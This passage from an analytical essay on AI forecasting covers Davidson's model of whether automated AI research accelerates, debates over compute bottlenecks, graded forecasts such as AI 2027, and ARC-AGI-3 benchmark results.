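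However, OpenAI's question compared its best models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the 1.3 figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Anthropic may also use AI more effectively than OpenAI does. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly above 10–12%. AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public evidence doesn't establish that its share is 80%.

### When does the loop accelerate?

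A faster pace today doesn't guarantee an ever faster pace later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of how soon AI will automate AI research from the question of whether progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. He divides the feedback loop into three steps:

- **Capability to labour.** Better AI does more research work, and does it better.
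- **Labour to total effort.** Research also needs chips for experiments, so doubling the labour may not double the effort.
- **Effort to capability.** More effort produces better AI, though the next improvement is usually harder to find than the last.

Davidson's post has no formula, but the growth models behind it imply one. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three steps, each measured as the number of doublings that come out for each doubling that goes in. Measure capability by the software term in effective compute, and for the last step count all the research effort a company has ever made. Progress accelerates if

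$$a \times b \times c > 1$$

To see why, suppose the company's total past effort doubles. Its software then doubles $c$ times, its research labour $a \times c$ times, and its yearly effort $a \times b \times c$ times. If $a \times b \times c$ is above 1, yearly effort has more than doubled while the total has only doubled, so the next doubling of the total takes less time.

Davidson's 2023 estimate for $c$ was 1.25, from what he called shaky data, and Greenblatt's formula makes $b$ equal to 0.55. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which makes $a$ at least 1 if AI does all the research. If each one also gets better, $a$ could be higher, and 2 is an illustration. Suppose the first doubling of software takes six months:

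| Case | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Product | Fifth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers become more numerous and better | 2 | 0.55 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 2.6 months |
| They only become more numerous | 1 | 0.55 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 12 months |
| They become more numerous and better, but people still supply 30% of research labour | 1.4 | 0.55 | 1.25 | 0.96 | 6.5 months |

In the last case, a fixed group of people supplies the judgement, and their work combines with AI's as labour and chips do in Greenblatt's formula. That is enough to make an accelerating loop steady. If AI's work were a poorer substitute for theirs, as in the weak-link formula, $a$ would keep falling as AI improved.

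Even if the feedback loop doesn't accelerate, Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster. If it does accelerate, Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow progress eventually, producing an S-curve, but the point at which that will happen is unknown.

METR's report led Davidson to think that the step from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the capability index brought a large rise in useful research work. His view of the other two steps changed only slightly, and he is still unsure whether an accelerating loop will occur.

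### Which bottleneck views does METR's finding weaken?

Some economists expect computing power to hold research back almost completely, so that speeding up labour achieves little unless chips speed up too. Davidson argues that the report rules this out, because progress nearly doubled when labour sped up and computing power didn't.

The weak-link formula shows how strong his view is. If labour and computing power have equal weight, then at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, even unlimited labour would raise research effort only 1.35 times, so AI's help could not have produced a 1.7-fold speed-up. At 0.5 the limit is twofold, and reaching 1.7 would take nearly six times as much labour. At an elasticity of 1, which Greenblatt's formula assumes, there is no limit.

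Davidson's argument assumes that experimental computing power kept growing on trend, which Tadepalli doubts. If its growth sped up, labour and computing power rose together, and the strong view of the bottleneck could still be right. Even if it didn't, a weaker view could be right, in which extra labour helps now but runs short of chips after another few doublings. Davidson has always considered this the most plausible kind of bottleneck. He adds that some new methods may work only in very large training runs, so nobody can discover them without more computing power.

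### Does AI research need the missing abilities?

Forecasters have a good defence against the charge that they ignore social and physical skill. They argue that takeoff requires only the abilities used in AI research, because a system that becomes superhuman at research can then work out how to acquire the others. On this view, it doesn't matter that today's agents are bad at running shops. They are right that improving a training method doesn't require being able to fold laundry, but some parts of their argument are weaker.

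The early part of the argument faces its hardest test on judgement, because people at the laboratories still supply most of the judgement. If AI's judgement improves as fast as its coding, the defence succeeds. If it takes several years longer, people remain in the loop, and the last row of the table shows the possible effect.

Computing power limits research even if AI has every relevant ability. Researchers with better judgement waste fewer experiments, which partly makes up for scarce chips. Judgement can't make up for the whole shortage, because some questions can only be answered by running experiments.

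Chip making matters most when the software loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, because computing power for training then has to keep growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and higher spending currently multiply that computing power almost fourfold a year. Better chip designs alone wouldn't sustain that growth, because building factories and making chips takes time. If the product of the three steps is well above 1, a laboratory could make a lot of progress with the chips it already has.

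Robots matter at the last step of the argument, when a superhuman AI researcher has to acquire the missing abilities. It might invent a way to learn from far fewer examples, as people do, or build better simulations. But it would still have to test the results on real objects, and a robot can't practise pouring coffee faster than coffee pours. Feedback is slow for other abilities too. For example, even a very clever system has to wait a year to find out whether a client stays that long.

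Tadepalli points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, whereas people who expect slow progress mostly dispute what happens afterwards. They think collecting data in other fields will delay the move from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything. METR's report has no evidence for or against this, so someone who held this view in October has no reason to drop it now.

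### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI training company Mechanize, expect most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and they reject the idea that research comes first. They argue that research has never produced growth by itself, because new ideas raise output only when firms build equipment, train staff and invent complementary products. They compare talk of an intelligence explosion to explaining the industrial revolution by horsepower alone, because both single out one input and leave out the rest.

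They also doubt that AI could automate research while leaving most other jobs alone. A researcher's job includes managing projects, persuading colleagues and noticing when something looks odd. A system that could do all of that could also do much other office work, so automation would already be widespread by the time research was fully automated. The three have a commercial interest in this view, since their company aims to help automate work generally.

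Their argument about growth is strong. The sixfold limit in Davidson's own model supports it, since unlimited thinking doesn't supply more equipment. AI's abilities could therefore take off inside the laboratories while output grew much more slowly. Anyone who forecasts explosive growth from a research loop also has to explain how the equipment would get built.

The argument about the order of events is weaker. AI's abilities have proved very uneven, and laboratories can rearrange research around what their agents do well. Claude Opus 5.5 already chooses experiments more efficiently than experts on set tasks, while ordinary employment has barely changed. But agents still fail at the open-ended parts of research that most resemble other people's jobs, as Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu would predict.

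Checking whether the speed-up at Anthropic extends beyond well-specified tasks would test both sides. If it does, newer models should also be improving about twice as fast as before at freelance projects, long negotiations and controlling robots. Nobody can make that comparison yet for freelance work, because the Remote Labor Index began in October 2025, the same month that the acceleration began, according to METR. Tests of client relationships and of robots in unfamiliar homes have even shorter records, or none.

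## Have these forecasts been too fast or too slow?

If forecasters overrate problem-solving, AI progress should be slower than they forecast. Benchmark scores have instead mostly risen faster than forecast. But critics mainly doubt that high scores carry over to everything else, so forecasts of useful work and economic effects test their argument better, and fewer of those forecasts have reached their target dates.

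### Test scores

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd calls that a small error, though the longest of these took three times as long as predicted.

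Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The table also includes a 2025 survey by AI Digest, which Epoch AI helped to analyse.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
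| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest survey) | 81% |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

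Todd was more bullish than most people on the panel, yet expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. He gives two reasons why his forecast was too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged gains at low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and a similar step later on takes a score from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

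The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected AI to be worse at having new insights than at answering hard questions with known answers. Critics make a similar argument about benchmarks, but in mathematics it made his forecast less accurate.

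### Work and the economy

Revenue also grew faster than expected. Even AI 2027, a deliberately fast scenario, put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026. This is only a weak test of the bottleneck claim, because forecasters who predict explosive growth mostly expect it in later years, after AI has automated far more work.

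People who predicted the fate of a particular job have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, of which five had come due by September. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four wrong ones were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Geoffrey Hinton has since admitted the radiologist prediction was wrong.

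This is the pattern critics would expect, since the one success was a contest of set problems. But five predictions are a small sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones, which are likely to be extreme. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, so some companies evidently thought agents had joined the workforce.

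*What 2026 Looks Like*, a longer scenario written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, shows a similar split. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reports that its technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would start writing notes to themselves and then become agents. Most of its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions failed. Kokotajlo could predict what AI would be able to do by extending a trend, but he had no comparable trend for how people would respond.

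### How has AI 2027 held up?

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each measurable prediction, they calculated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule. The overall figure was about 0.65, so a year of the scenario would take about 18 months at that pace.

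The individual results varied widely:

- AI 2027 had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- METR's time horizons at 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as the forecasters' central projection, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
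- AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had overestimated its effect at the start.

They judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on schedule, including its description of agents that impressed people in demonstrations but were unreliable in practice. They may have been generous in grading their own forecasts, and the summary figure depends on the method. It is 0.84 if you take the median of the individual predictions instead of first grouping them by topic. But the forecasts are specific and they published their grades, so anyone can check the grading.

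Progress has since moved closer to the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put its pace at 70–90% of the scenario's in August. If AI had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast by November, as METR's estimates imply, Lifland and colleagues calculate that this acceleration was five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. The 1.7 figure depends on METR's disputed guess about how much of the speed-up AI caused, so it is weaker evidence than the revenue or the test scores.

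In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August he moved it to November 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030. AI 2027 has therefore been too fast, but only by months so far, and its authors' forecasts were too slow after they moved their dates later.

### Which forecasts get scored?

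Much of this record consists of forecasts about benchmark scores and revenue, because those can be checked quickly. None of these comparisons tests a forecast of how long an AI manager would keep its clients, or of whether its decisions would look wise five years later. The abilities that critics worry about produce the fewest gradable questions, so a good record on graded questions doesn't show that forecasts of those abilities are accurate.

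The timing of Todd's comparison also biases it toward finding that forecasts were too slow. He published it in October 2026, when many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. He could count a forecast as too slow if models had already passed the predicted level, but he couldn't count one as too fast until its deadline had passed.

Overall success rates don't help much either. The annual State of AI Report graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, but that doesn't show whether the wrong ones were too fast or too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. On 38 questions settled by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. But the tournament also covered climate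 change, nuclear war and pandemics, so this result doesn't contradict Todd's finding that experts did better on AI.

### Abilities that AI was supposed to need

Claims that AI will stall because it lacks some human quality are hard to grade, since few have a deadline. Dreyfus argued that a computer can't be intelligent without a body, but he set no deadline. Models without bodies have since proved theorems and out-argued champion debaters, so those abilities don't require one. Dreyfus's doubts about the optimists of his time held up better. In 1958 Newell and Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years for one to beat the champion.

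A common view about meaning was more clearly wrong. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls the assumption in 1983 that programmers would have to build the connection between words and their meanings into a machine. Language models instead learn to represent the meanings of words by predicting which word comes next. Forecasters usually don't need to know whether this amounts to real understanding.

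In 2022, LeCun and Browning claimed that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. That claim may never be properly tested, because developers now also train leading models on images and by trial and error. Brooks's prediction that profitable, dexterous humanoid robots are more than ten years away can't be confirmed before 2035.

Critics' examples often go out of date before their general point does. Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between Narayanan and Mitchell, describes chatbots that announce their choice first in rock-paper-scissors, lose every round, and then suggest that the other player must be good at reading robot minds. The published version includes a note that a newer kind of image generator no longer makes another mistake the two discussed, but that the lack of context is a broader issue. Narayanan and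 Mitchell may well be right about that, but when a claim's examples no longer hold, it needs new ones before anybody can test it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has been both wrong and right about AI. According to Todd, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". But Marcus had also argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned out to build such models when it played unfamiliar games. The games tested an ability that AI had seemed to lack only six months earlier.

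### ARC-AGI-3

The test was ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019. Models scored below 20% on the first version until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and both earlier versions are now close to solved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a reason to discount those successes. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The test's designers suspect that something like this happened, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code correctly although its instructions hadn't mentioned it.

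The third version replaces still pictures with small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. Each game has at least six levels, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and checked that a million random moves wouldn't complete a level beyond the first. People can solve every game, most of them in a few minutes.

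Scores on the test depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people. A model can think for any length of time between moves, but random actions lower its score. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. According to The Decoder, the test's creators said this showed how far AI was from human-like adaptability.

Much of the later rise came from changing what models could remember. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. An adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. Switching on those two features tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's results, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives those of later ones:

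| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes the near-perfect score to the software around the model. That software explains the last 37 points, but not the rise from under 1% to 62.7% on the standard setup in less than six months.

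It is also debatable which setup is fairer. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next without writing it down, so the adapted setup is arguably the better comparison for a short game. An agent that works in an office for a year will have to choose what to record, and the standard setup comes closer to testing that. GPT-6.2 Astra's 30-point gap between the two setups suggests that it is still fairly bad at choosing what to record.

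Models released since March could have practised on the 25 public games, though ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on a separate set that it doesn't publish. *Schema* (2026) suggests that models had the underlying ability before they could have practised. Models trained before the games came out score at most 30% on the basic setup, but agents do as well as people when they have tools for writing each game's rules as a program and checking the program against what happens. On one game level, an agent that used a program needed 279 actions, while one that described the rules in prose needed 1,219. However, this test used the public games, so its designers could have tuned their tools to them.

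### Does the ability fall, or only the part that can be tested?

One reading of this history is that AI gains each missing ability soon after somebody finds a way to measure it. Learning in an unfamiliar world seemed to be a basic weakness of language models in March, but by September it was a strength. If so, critics have mistaken abilities that AI didn't have yet for ones it couldn't acquire.

The other reading is that AI is advancing quickly only on the part of intelligence that can be measured. ARC-AGI-3 tests goal-setting, but each game is designed with a way to win, and the model only has to find it. The game also pauses between moves, and a person can finish it in 20 minutes. A shopkeeper deciding whether to stop selling bread has none of these advantages. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, praises the result but expects the model to perform best where answers are easy to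 check and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If the first reading is right, models should master it within a year or so and also start to propose research questions that specialists think are worth pursuing. If the second is right, scores could rise just as quickly, because developers would have a new target to train for, but agents would remain poor at choosing research questions. A high score would therefore fit both readings, while scores that stayed low for years would count against the first.

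Abilities that developers weren't training for are more informative. General-purpose models overtook expert debaters at persuasion without special training, which supports the first reading. Rapidly rising scores on the Remote Labor Index also support it, but less strongly, because developers may have trained for that kind of work. The best support for the second reading is that Claude Opus 4.8 chose research experiments about as well as experts when it had a score to improve, but chose badly when it didn't.

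Researchers could test which of the two readings is right by choosing some tasks now, keeping them private and giving them to each new generation of models. Testing a model on research questions might take a few weeks, but testing it on client relationships would take a year or more, and by then developers will have replaced the model several times.
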